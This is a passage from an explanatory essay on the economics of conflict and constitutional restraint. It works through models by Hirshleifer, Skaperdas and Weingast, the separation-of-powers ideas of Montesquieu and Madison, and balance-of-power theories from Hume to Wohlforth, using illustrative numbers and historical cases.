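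Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) uses this idea to work out when rivals can coexist without a government. Each rival divides its resources between producing things and fighting for more resources. A book-chapter version of the essay (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) includes among its examples gangs in Prohibition Chicago, miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals. These are all anarchic, but "Anarchy is not chaos", and some such arrangements last.

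Whether they last depends on feedback between rounds, because each party fights with the resources it won in the round before. Suppose one rival starts with twice the other's resources. Both spend the same fraction on fighting, and each then gets a share of the total equal to its *p*. If *m* is 0.5, the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.4, then 1.2, then 1.1, so the smaller rival catches up. If *m* is 1, the ratio stays at 2. If *m* is 3, it rises to 8 and then to 512, when the larger rival has 99.8% of the total.

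Anarchy in Hirshleifer's model therefore requires strongly diminishing returns to fighting. It also requires incomes high enough to survive on, because a rival that can no longer feed itself drops out even where fighting is indecisive.

The result depends on treating each rival as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a value of *m* above one, but finds that groups can coexist even at such values once the model includes the difficulty of getting a group's members to act together. This is presumably because members leave the fighting to one another. Hausken also finds that coexistence is easier to upset when the groups are equal in size, which counts against using these models to argue for parity.

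### When patience favours war

A higher *d* strengthens promises, as the repeated-game formula implies, only if the victims of a breach will still be around to punish it. Skaperdas gives a simple example in which they may not be. Two states share 100 units of output in each of two periods, and each spends 20 on arms per period. If they settle, each nets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each has an even chance of taking what is left, so each expects to net 20 that period. But the winner eliminates the loser, and in the second period has all 100 units and needs no arms.

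Settling is worth 30 + 30*d* to each side and fighting is worth 20 + 50*d*, so war is the better choice whenever *d* is above one half. At *d* = 0.9, each side expects 65 from war and 57 from peace, even though they are equally strong and the war destroys a fifth of a year's output. In the oil-field case, the same level of patience protected a gain of 18. Here it makes war the better choice, because a successful attack leaves nobody to impose *L*.

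Skaperdas thinks this combination of patience and unenforceable treaties is an underrated cause of war, and suggests it could account for the conquests of Alexander, Napoleon and Hitler. A two-period example is thin support for such a broad suggestion, and it does not show what any of them actually considered. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, includes the general point that longer time horizons can lead to fighting instead of settlement.

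### What the models leave out

Both kinds of model assume that the parties are self-interested, so they can work out what follows if the restraint claim is true but cannot show that it is. Skaperdas concedes that his approach treats states as single actors with purely material concerns. He thinks this may have been accurate when kings fought wars as private affairs, but less so since Napoleon, as nationalism and ideas of legitimacy came to matter more.

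*War or peace?* (2006) criticises earlier analyses of anarchy for giving everyone the same preferences. Like Hobbes, it assumes that some people are moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, while others want to dominate. A moderate's *g* is zero or negative, so their promise needs no threat behind it. Someone who enjoys domination for its own sake may have a much larger *g* than an outsider would guess. The models also hold these preferences fixed, so they leave out the possibility that years of peaceful dealings make a party less inclined to cheat.

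Some of the pessimism in Hirshleifer's model comes from its formula for the odds of winning, which depend on the ratio of the two forces. Two unarmed parties have an even chance, but if one buys even a single rifle, that party is certain to win. Peace without arms is therefore never an equilibrium, as Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. An unarmed party then keeps some chance, and disarmed peace can be stable. In his example, two rivals for a prize worth 100 both spend nothing and get 50 each. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suits an open battlefield with full information, while the difference formula is better where there are refuges and where victors get tired or distracted. Most real conflicts seem closer to the second description.

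Dowd objects that Hirshleifer considered only disputes that people settle by violence. Because fighting is wasteful, people have a reason to look for arbitrators and rules, and Dowd argues that settlers in the American West did so before the state arrived. Dowd accepts that violent anarchy is fragile, but thinks peaceful anarchy can replace it.

Norms can matter even when both sides could still resort to force. In another of Skaperdas's models, two sides contest a resource and can either fight over it or divide it. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If the norm is to divide it strictly according to each side's chance of winning, each spends 25 on arms. If the norm gives less weight to those chances, each spends 20. The split is even in both cases, so the second norm leaves each side 5 better off without changing the balance between them.

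The simple formulas also assume nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the others wrongly believe the strong state has cheated and start punishing it forever. The state then has less to lose by really cheating, as if *d* had fallen from 0.9 to 0.855. With *L* at 2, the largest gain the threat can outweigh drops from 18 to about 11.8. More forgiving punishments would reduce the damage from false alarms but would also weaken the threat.

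Outsiders seldom know how patient a government is, either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies which agreements survive if the players' strategies have to work for a range of values of *d*. This requirement rules out more outcomes when the players can observe less of one another's actions.

The parties may also disagree about *L*. Skaperdas notes that war can be an equilibrium when the two sides hold different beliefs about their situation. The Melians and the Athenian envoys, for example, disagreed about what Sparta and the other neutrals would do. If both had held the same estimate, Melos might have surrendered before the siege, or Athens might have accepted Melos's neutrality.

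## How can divided powers hold a government to its constitution?

Hobbes argued that anyone who could limit a sovereign would be the real sovereign, so every check would need another check above it. A century later, the French judge Montesquieu proposed having powers check each other, with none above the rest. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that everyone who holds power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. To prevent this, "power should be a check to power".

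### Montesquieu and Madison

Montesquieu distinguished the powers of making laws, carrying out public decisions such as war and peace, and judging crimes and disputes. He thought citizens were in danger wherever one person or body held two of these powers, because a king who also makes the laws can make tyrannical ones and then enforce them tyrannically. His model was England, which he idealised somewhat. Nobles and commoners each had their own house of the legislature, and either house could reject what the other passed. The king could reject laws too, though he could not write them. Montesquieu thought the king needed this veto to defend himself, since a legislature that could give itself any power it liked "would soon destroy all the other powers".

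Venice also had separate bodies for the three powers, but their members all came from the same nobility, so Montesquieu thought the city had almost a single power. Separate offices are of little use if the people in them want the same things.

James Madison drew on Montesquieu in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed American constitution. Critics complained that the draft mixed the powers it was supposed to separate, for example by letting the president veto laws and the Senate try impeachments. Madison answered in *Federalist No. 47* that limited overlap does not lead to tyranny. He read Montesquieu as objecting only when whoever holds all of one power also holds all of another. Some overlap is necessary, since a president with no part in lawmaking could not block a law that stripped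 the presidency of its powers.

In *Federalist No. 48*, Madison asked whether it would be enough to mark the boundaries between the branches precisely in a constitution and trust these "parchment barriers". Most American states had relied on them, and he thought they had failed. He worried most about legislatures. The legislature alone, he wrote, "has access to the pockets of the people", and it can influence the pay of everyone else in government. A governor who depends on the assembly for a salary will hesitate to defy it, even when the constitution permits it.

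*Federalist 51* proposes giving the people who run each branch both the means and the motive to resist the others. The means include the president's veto and the judges' secure tenure and salaries. The motive comes from the officials' own love of power, as long as each official's interest is "connected with the constitutional rights of the place". A president who enjoys power will veto a bill that transfers some of it to Congress, and senators who like having a say over appointments will not let the president make them alone. They can do this without caring about the constitution. Madison admitted that needing such devices may be "a reflection on human nature", but he thought the same was true of government in general.

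### When officials are loyal to a party

Madison's argument assumes that officials want their own branch to be powerful. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) objects that Madison never explained why they would. Elected politicians get ahead mainly by achieving the policies they or their voters want. A senator who agrees with the president about taxes gains little by obstructing the president's tax bill, even if passing it makes the Senate look weak.

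In a 2006 article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", Levinson and Richard Pildes had made the related argument that competition between parties had largely replaced competition between branches. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, Congress investigates and obstructs much as Madison hoped. But when one party holds both, most of its members in Congress treat the president as their leader, so the check is weak. Montesquieu saw a similar problem in Venice, where the separate bodies of government were all drawn from the same nobility. If Levinson and Pildes are right, Americans live under two rather different systems depending on the last election, even though the text of their constitution is the same in both.

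Gregory Elinson, another legal scholar, doubts that divided government is much of a remedy. He finds that opposition control of Congress has yet to produce a sustained defence of its powers against the president. He draws on the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and on major attempts to reform immigration, health care and Social Security to argue that disagreements within parties matter more. A president whose party controls both houses can still lose if that party is divided, while a united minority can protect a president from removal, which takes two-thirds of the Senate.

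South Korea's crisis of 2024 offers some support to both views. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Within hours, 190 of its 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. But when the opposition tried to impeach him four days later, nearly all of his party's members walked out, and the motion failed. A second motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, after at least a dozen members of his party voted for it. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. An assembly controlled by his party might never have held the vote on martial law, but the opposition still needed votes from his party to impeach him.

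### Why would anyone powerful obey a constitution?

Levinson also raises the more basic problem that judges have no army, although lawyers usually say that courts make governments obey constitutions. He borrows Matthew Stephenson's question of why people with money and guns submit to people "armed only with gavels". A stronger court doesn't solve this problem, because the government would still have to choose to obey it.

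The same problem applies to Madison's solution. In 1788 Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson that "overbearing majorities" had violated the bills of rights in every state, so he expected little from written rights when a majority opposed them. Yet written rules also created the Senate and the presidency. If a majority can ignore a rule that protects free speech, why can't it ignore the rule that gives every state two senators? Levinson calls the condition that such rules depend on *institutional stability*, and thinks Madison took it for granted.

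Institutions sometimes do give way to political pressure. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist Party tried to keep some of its power by filling the federal courts with its own supporters. Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law that had created the new judgeships, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into not opposing them.

Levinson argues that constitutional arrangements usually last mainly because they help people coordinate. Drivers may not care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Political opponents do care which constitution they live under, but many would rather accept an imperfect one than fight over every rule. A written text helps them settle on the same arrangement. This is clearest for low-stakes rules, such as the minimum age of a president, which nobody disputes. People also invest in the system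 they have. A lobbyist who has spent twenty years getting to know congressional committees does not want them abolished. And a party that expects to lose some future elections may want independent courts in place when it does.

These reasons weaken as the stakes rise. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union above the constitutional limits on his office, and the people who might have punished him for breaching them approved. Levinson notes that many Americans would still endorse his choice.

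Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson leaves out morality. Many people feel a duty to let the community decide what the public good requires, even when the decision goes against them, and Chafetz thinks this explains some of their obedience. Levinson, who anticipated part of this reply, doubts that moral feeling is enough, because people who want to do right may think their policies matter more than the rules that stand in the way. It is hard to tell from a government's obedience which explanation is right. An official may follow the rules out of duty, or because millions of voters feel that duty and would punish anyone who did not. The second case is consistent with the restraint claim, even though it depends on the voters' sense of duty.

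Madison thought written rights could help voters do this. He considered them weak against a majority, but thought they could be useful against officials who betrayed the majority, as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast used a model of a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B, to analyse how such a signal could work. The ruler moves first and may abuse A, B, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist or give in. A group that resists suffers some loss, and the ruler falls only if both resist.

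The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Weingast's. Groups A and B each start with 10, and holding office is worth 5 to the ruler. The ruler can abuse a group by taking 3 from it. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler loses office and the victim gets its 3 back. The table shows what everyone ends up with if the ruler takes 3 from A and leaves B alone.

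| Who resists | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Only A | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Only B | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B is better off standing aside whatever A does, since it keeps 10 instead of 9. A can predict this, and resisting alone would only reduce A from 7 to 6, so A gives in. The ruler keeps the money even though the two groups together could have removed him. He can make his position safer by giving B 1 of the 3 he took. B then gets 11 for standing aside, and would lose by helping A even if helping were free.

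Robbing both groups at once is riskier for the ruler. Each group is then left with 7 if neither resists, 6 if it resists alone and 9 if both resist, so each wants to resist if it expects the other to. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will resist. A expects 9*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 6 + 3*q*, from resisting and 7 from giving in, so it should resist only if *q* is above one third. If the ruler punishes rebels harshly enough that A loses 2 by resisting instead of 1, *q* must be above two thirds. If A loses 3, it gains nothing by resisting even if B is certain to join in. Censoring newspapers and breaking up meetings help a ruler keep *q* low, because people who can't talk to one another have trouble convincing each other that they will resist.

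When only A is the victim, B has a reason to help only if it expects that it may be next. Suppose the groups have an understanding that they will defend each other, and B will lose 3 in every later year if it breaks that understanding. With the repeated-game formula and a *d* of 0.9, those losses are worth 27 today, far more than the 1 that B loses by resisting. But a group that expects to remain the ruler's favourite loses nothing when the understanding collapses, so it has no reason to help.

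The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. Suppose A cares most about taxes imposed without consent and B about interference with its church. If each resists only over its own complaint, the ruler can commit both abuses, one after the other, and never face both groups together. Weingast regards this as a coordination problem that citizens struggle to solve by themselves because their situations differ. A constitution can help by publicly listing both acts as abuses. Each group then has reason to expect the other to resist either act, and the ruler has reason to expect resistance from both. He keeps 5 if he stays within the limits and ends up with 0 if he crosses them, so he stays within them.

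A constitution's text changes what people expect of one another, not how much force either side has, so the same text can be worthless where nobody expects anyone else to defend it. The repeated game has an equilibrium in which the ruler obeys the constitution, but it also has one in which the ruler robs everyone and each group gives in because it expects the others to. In a later version of the argument, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) points out that constitutions often come out of crises. This makes some sense, since a crisis can force groups that normally distrust one another to negotiate, and it gives them recent grievances to work from.

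### England after 1688

Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which fits it rather well. In the early 1680s Charles II went after the Whigs, a party that had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. Most of their rivals, the Tories, helped him or stood by. When James became king he turned on the Tories too, and dismissed many who would not support his religious policies. In June 1688 leading men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene. Some of James's own officers deserted to William, and James fled. Parliament then offered the throne to William and his wife Mary, and presented them with a declaration that listed acts no king could lawfully commit, such as raising money without its consent. As PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* explains the outcome, monarchs now had to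 respect their subjects' rights if they wanted to keep the throne. (William also brought an army of some 15,000 with him, so the story is not purely about Englishmen learning to cooperate.)

In a 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the settlement after the 1688 revolution made the English government a better borrower. Earlier kings had forced rich subjects to lend them money, and Charles II had stopped payment on much of his debt in 1672. In the article's abstract, which PolicyEd reproduces, North and Weingast argue that a rule the king can revise whenever he likes has quite different effects from the same rule when he can't. After 1688 the king could not raise taxes or change the terms of loans without Parliament, and judges gradually became harder for him to dismiss.

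North and Weingast's main evidence was how much people were willing to lend the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate it paid fell from around 14 percent in the early 1690s to about half that by the end of the decade, and to about 3 percent by the 1730s, even though such a sudden increase in debt would normally push the rate up. The Crown could borrow far more because it had given up the power to cheat its lenders.

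Economic historians have since questioned much of this. Gregory Clark looked at returns on land and other private assets over several centuries and found no visible break in 1688, although one would be expected if property had suddenly become much safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest on government debt stayed high and unstable for decades, and that wars explained much of its movement. A government at war with France also had reason to borrow more after 1688, and new taxes helped it to repay.

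Levinson asks why Parliament would have treated lenders any better than the king did. A parliament of landowners might have been glad to stop paying financiers out of taxes on land. The political scientist David Stasavage, whom Levinson cites, answers that it depended on who sat in Parliament. The government's promises were more believable when a coalition that included its creditors was in control. On this account, dividing power between king and Parliament was not enough, because creditors also needed allies inside the body with veto power. This seems the most plausible version of North and Weingast's argument, though it is much more modest than the original.

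### Whom does the agreement protect?

Citizens may have to vote against their own party to enforce a limit on it, as the early United States shows. In 1798 the governing Federalists made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, and prosecuted several opposition editors. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast writes that Madison and Jefferson believed the constitution had failed. He thinks it survived partly because enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their party was abusing its power, and switched sides in the election of 1800. In his model's terms, some members of B accepted a loss to help A.

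But Jefferson won by only eight electoral votes, and the constitution gave the southern states extra electors by counting three-fifths of their slaves, who could not vote. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery, which caused repeated crises. That exception was large, since the census of 1800 counted nearly 900,000 slaves, and the understanding that protected Federalists and Republicans from one another did not protect them.

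Weingast's model allows powerful groups to agree on limits that leave weaker ones unprotected. If a third group, C, cannot affect whether the ruler falls, A and B can agree on limits that protect only the two of them, and the ruler can take from C every year without violating those limits. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) describe a democracy as self-enforcing if "all parties with the power to disrupt democracy" have reason to follow the rules. Groups without that power need not be satisfied. Much like the people whom Gauthier's bargainers could leave out, they have to hope that someone inside the agreement cares about them or that one side will need their help.

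### How often do constitutions hold?

Alberts and colleagues estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within about sixteen years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, which covers constitutions of all kinds, estimates that more than half end before they are twenty years old.

These figures measure how long constitutions last, not whether governments obey them. A dictator may keep a constitution for decades because it never constrains the regime, and a democracy may replace one that everybody obeyed. To test whether written rights change what governments do, the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared constitutional texts with government practice in many countries. Constitutional rights that people exercise mostly as individuals, such as free speech, had little detectable effect on how governments behaved. Rights that belong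 to organisations, including the right to form unions and political parties, had more effect.

Chilton and Versteeg explain the difference by the fact that a union has members, money and lawyers, and will fight for its own existence. Someone the police have silenced for a blog post may have none of these. This is close to Madison's combination of means and motive, except that the defenders are outside the government. It also fits Weingast's model, since an organisation makes it easier for many people to resist at once. The evidence is correlational, though. Countries where unions are already strong may be the ones that write the right to unionise into their constitutions, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out.

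Such expectations are also hard to create on purpose. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), a review that Weingast co-wrote, describes two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and in countries changing their political system. Reformers can copy another country's constitutional text more easily than they can copy what its citizens expect of one another.

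### Weakening the checks one at a time

Recent threats to constitutions have often come from elected leaders who dismantle checks gradually and more or less legally. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010 but two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution. It adopted a new one without the opposition's support, added judges to the Constitutional Court, reduced the court's powers and forced many older judges in other courts to retire, none of which required breaking the old rules.

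A ruler can take a lot in small steps because each step may be too small to be worth resisting. Suppose the ruler in the earlier example takes half a unit at a time from each of the two groups. Even if the groups were certain to resist together, each would lose 1 by resisting and get back only 0.5, so neither resists. After six such steps each group has lost 3, which it would have fought to keep if the ruler had tried to take it all at once. To stop this, the groups have to treat the first half-unit as the beginning of a larger loss. That is easier if the constitution draws a sharp line, such as a two-term limit, than if it uses a word like "reasonable", which people can argue about for years.

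Party loyalty makes agreement even harder. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of respondents put democratic principles first when this meant abandoning their party or preferred policies, and strong partisans were less willing to do so than others. Hypothetical choices may not match real votes. Still, the results suggest that few voters may act like those whom Weingast credits with saving the constitution in 1800, although fewer may be enough in a close election.

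In its 2025 report, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that elected leaders were especially likely to erode democracy in unequal countries, including some rich, long-standing democracies. They think inequality makes voters more polarised and less attached to their institutions. If so, its effect is similar to that of the ruler's bribe to B, because people who fear the other party more than their own leader will tolerate a great deal from that leader.

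Losing office can also become too dangerous for a leader to accept. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, writes that giving up power is dangerous where people lack liberty, and that this leads governments to stifle the opposition. A leader who expects to lose only an election has much less to fear from following the rules than one who expects to lose his property or go to prison. Limits on what winners can do to losers therefore make it easier for the next loser to leave office.

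### Restraint without an equal

None of the groups in this section could have defeated the state by force. Courts and parliaments don't command armies of their own, and English lenders could not have taken the Treasury by force. Even a majority of the population may be unable to overpower its rulers. Levinson remarks that minorities with better weapons, more money or better organisation have probably ruled for most of history, whereas Madison assumed that physical power lay with the majority.

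These groups can withhold the obedience on which, as Hobbes saw, a ruler's power largely rests. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers at the Assembly were much better armed than the legislators, but Yoon needed them to act, and enough of them were reluctant.

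A leader who needs supporters may even want limits on his own power. To win power, he has to promise rewards to the people who help him, and they know he may not deliver afterwards. If they sit on a council where they can compare how he has treated each of them, cheating one may lose him the rest. This makes his promises more believable, so he can recruit more people than a rival whom nobody can hold to account.

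Constitutional restraint therefore needs two things, and either can fail without the other. People must be able to coordinate, so they must agree on what counts as a breach and expect one another to act on it. The ruler must also depend on them enough for their refusal to hurt him. With the earlier numbers, perfect coordination stops the ruler because he would lose an office worth 5 along with whatever he took. If joint resistance could take only 1 from him and he could keep the 3 he took from A, he would still gain 2, however well the groups coordinated and however clear the constitution was. A ruler is closer to that position if he has enough oil revenue to do without taxes, or enough foreign mercenaries to do without his own army. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would bring other rulers closer to it.

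The restraint claim thus does not require anyone to be as strong as the state. Nor do the branches have to be equally strong for the system to work, since the courts have much the least physical force, and Montesquieu described the judicial power as "next to nothing". But a government that attacks another country rarely needs help from that country's taxpayers or soldiers, at least until it tries to rule them, so its victims usually can't stop it by refusing to cooperate. They need their own armies or allies with armies.

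## How do theories of the balance of power expect states to respond to a rising power?

A state that cannot stop a stronger neighbour by itself can arm, look for allies, come to terms with the neighbour or leave the problem to another state. The balancing claim is that states tend to arm or find allies. Realists disagree about what alarms states, which states will act, and whether any will still act once the strong state is far enough ahead.

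### From Hume to Morgenthau

Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), argued that the ancient Greeks followed the idea long before anyone named it. Athens backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra in 371 BC, then changed sides. Hume attributed the switch to jealousy of Thebes, though the Athenians claimed to be acting out of generosity towards the defeated Spartans. He thought the same feeling lay behind ostracism, the Athenian custom of banishing a citizen who had become too prominent, and that it made enemies for a leading state "however moderate in the exercise of its authority".

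Hume saw Rome as the great exception to balancing. It conquered its neighbours one after another without facing a general coalition. Rhodes and the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, even helped Rome in its wars against the kings Philip and Antiochus. Hume found only one ruler in Roman history who seemed to understand the danger, Hiero of Syracuse, a Roman ally who helped Carthage so that Rome would still have a rival. Hume therefore regarded balancing as common sense that rulers often ignore.

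Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, defined the balance in *The Law of Nations* (1758) as an arrangement in which no ruler can dominate and "prescribe laws to the others". He thought making states nearly equal would be the surest way to keep the balance, but rejected the proposal because nobody could do it without injustice, and differences in trade, industry and military skill would soon undo it. He preferred alliances among the weaker states.

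Vattel also asked whether a state may attack a neighbour merely for growing stronger. He answered that power is a threat only when combined with the will to misuse it, although he thought the two usually go together. The right to act first depends on the probability of the danger multiplied by its size (*p* × *L* in the earlier notation). A neighbour's record of aggression raises *p*, but such estimates can be wrong. European powers went to war to keep a French prince off the Spanish throne. He held on to it, and Vattel concluded that their policy had been "too suspicious".

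In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau argued that when states all want more power, they end up checking one another. According to McCallion, Morgenthau gave a special role to a "holder of the balance", a state such as Britain that supports whichever side is weaker. Morgenthau did not think the balance worked reliably. Since nobody can measure power exactly, a careful government wants a margin of safety, which leaves its rivals feeling inferior. He thought European rulers had kept the competition within bounds partly because they shared moral standards.

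### Balances that nobody intends

Kenneth Waltz wanted to explain balances of power without relying on human nature or skilful statesmen. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) contrasts his view with that of Morgenthau, who thought people want power for its own sake. Waltz saw power as a means to security and thought a state could have too much of it, because a very strong state frightens others into opposing it.

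Kenneth Waltz's argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) assumes only that states live in anarchy and want to survive. They may have other goals, but they cannot pursue them once conquered. Each state therefore has to look after its own safety, which Waltz calls self-help. If one state pulls far ahead, the prudent response for the others is to arm or join forces, because even if they trust its present government, they cannot know how the next one will behave. States that neglect this tend to lose territory or independence, and the rest learn from their misfortune, so over time power moves back towards a balance.

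A balance of power can form even if no state wants one. Waltz compared this to a market, in which every firm wants higher profits but competition pushes prices down to a level that none of them chose. He also explained why states don't simply join the likely winner, as politicians do in a contest for their party's leadership. Losing candidates can back the victor and still hope for a seat in the cabinet, but a state that helps the strongest power win may not survive to benefit.

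Waltz predicted that balances of power would recur, but he accepted that particular states might not help form them. *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) points to a tension between this theory and its use to predict which alliances particular states will form.

John Mearsheimer starts from assumptions similar to Waltz's, but concludes in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power should dominate its region if it gets the chance, because it can never know how much power will be enough. Waltz would expect the attempt to provoke a coalition. Mearsheimer replies that it sometimes works, as it did for the United States in the Americas. He argues that oceans make distant conquest too difficult for any state to realistically dominate the whole world, so the best a state can hope for is to dominate its own region and prevent anyone else from dominating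 another.

Mearsheimer also expects the weaker states to act later than Waltz's argument might suggest. Stopping a rising power is expensive, and each state would prefer to leave it to another, a tactic political scientists call buck-passing. Hume complained that Britain encouraged this by being so keen to oppose France that its allies "always reckon upon our force as upon their own". In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany. Christensen and Snyder explain such choices by what leaders believe about warfare. Leaders who think defence is easy feel safe waiting, while those who think the attacker has the advantage tie themselves closely to their allies, as in 1914.

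### Threats and rewards

Stephen Walt, another realist, thinks that states balance against threats, of which power is only a part. In *The origins of alliances* (1987), he names four things that make a state threatening: its aggregate power (its total resources), its proximity, its offensive capability and its perceived intentions. A country with many tanks near the border is more alarming than an equally rich one with coastal forts across an ocean, particularly if the nearer country's leaders talk about recovering lost provinces.

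Walt agrees with Waltz that balancing against a dominant state is usually safer than bandwagoning with it. Walt (1985) wrote in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that joining the dominant state means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Joining the weaker side also brings more influence, because that side needs the help more.

The two theories predict different Cold War alliances. The United States was richer and stronger overall than the Soviet Union, so if only power mattered, Western Europe and Japan should have leaned towards Moscow, but they sided with the United States. Walt explains that the Soviet Union was close to them, had a large army suited to seizing territory and was openly committed to spreading communism. His theory also allows for lopsided coalitions, such as the one that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 with far more force than Iraq had.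 It also implies that allies may turn against a state whose power has not changed if they come to think it means them harm.

Both theories mostly concern states that fear losing something. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that many states want to gain something. Walt had treated bandwagoning mainly as giving in to a threat, but a dissatisfied state may welcome an aggressor's rise in the hope of sharing the gains. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when France had nearly lost to Germany. Schweller calls such opportunists jackals, to distinguish them from the wolves that lead the attack and the lions that defend the existing order. Vattel had described similar rulers as "dazzled by the glare of a present advantage", and warned that the power they served would one day swallow them or their successors.

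If Schweller is right, the resistance a rising power meets depends on how many other states are content with what they have. A conqueror with land to give away may gain allies as it grows. Contented states may also fail to act. E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book, *Unanswered Threats* (2006), describes his interest in "underbalancing", in which states do not respond to a danger most of them can see. He blames this largely on divisions within governments and societies.

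### Too strong to balance

William Wohlforth argued in a 1999 article, and again with Stephen Brooks in *World Out of Balance* (2008), that even frightened states will stop balancing if the leader is far enough ahead. Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) quotes Wohlforth as saying that there is "a threshold concentration of power" beyond which a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly".

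A hypothetical example shows why there might be a threshold of power above which a leading state is hard to balance. Suppose the leader has 30 units of power and its three rivals have 25, 20 and 15. Any two rivals together outweigh the leader, so a coalition can succeed even if one refuses to join. Now suppose the leader has 50 units and four rivals have 20, 15, 12 and 8. Together the rivals have 55, but without even the smallest they have only 47. The leader can break up the coalition by buying off one member, and whichever rival first proposes a coalition risks punishment before the others have committed themselves. Each rival therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the leader, although all of them might prefer a balance.

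Geography made the problem worse for rivals of the United States. An ocean separated them from it but not from one another, so a Chinese military build-up would worry Japan and India before it seriously threatened Washington. Layne also notes that balancing against an existing hegemon is harder than balancing against a rising one. For the parity proposal, this means that coalitions may prevent dominance but are much less likely to end it. A state that became dominant before others noticed might never face a balancing coalition.

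Other scholars replied that states were already balancing by nonmilitary means. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, in separate articles in 2005, described *soft balancing*, in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and law to hinder a dominant state. Their main example was resistance to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from Turkish territory.

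Brooks and Wohlforth answered that governments have always argued over policy, and that those opposing the 2003 invasion of Iraq had other reasons to object, such as public opinion at home or commercial interests. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander made a similar criticism. The dispute is partly about motive. If France would have opposed the same invasion by a much weaker United States, its opposition was an ordinary disagreement, but if it was trying to limit American power in general, the word *balancing* is easier to defend. Soft balancing can qualify as countervailing force either way, but the losses it imposed in 2003 were too small to stop the invasion.

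Layne describes two further policies. In *economic prebalancing*, a state postpones a military challenge until it has closed the economic and technological gap. In *leash-slipping*, an ally that does not fear attack builds up its own forces so that it can act independently. Including these policies widens the range of behaviour that counts as balancing, which makes it easier to confirm the claim that states balance.

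### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other state was close to matching the United States. Waltz and Layne both predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise to balance it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz still called a one-power world the least durable arrangement. He expected the dominant state to weaken itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and other states to fear it even if it behaved moderately. He named China, Japan, Russia and a European coalition as candidates to restore the balance. He argued that balancing was taking longer because the Cold War had left only one great power, while earlier great wars had left several.

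Layne was blunter in 2006, writing of his own forecast and Waltz's, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He still defended the reasoning behind them, but thought he and Waltz had overlooked the possible challengers' internal problems and the pressures on those states both to side with the United States and to oppose it.

| Theory | Expected response to American dominance | Awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
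| Waltz | Major powers arm or ally until a balance returns | Germany and Japan stayed under American protection |
| Mearsheimer | Little balancing against a distant power; American troops go home unless a new power threatens to dominate Europe or Asia | The troops stayed in Europe |
| Walt | States that feel threatened balance, while others remain friendly | Allies were slow to react to American threats in 2025 |
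| Schweller | States join the American side when they expect to gain | Many that joined also feared Russia |
| Brooks and Wohlforth | No serious attempt to balance while the lead is large enough | China built up its forces during the period of American dominance |
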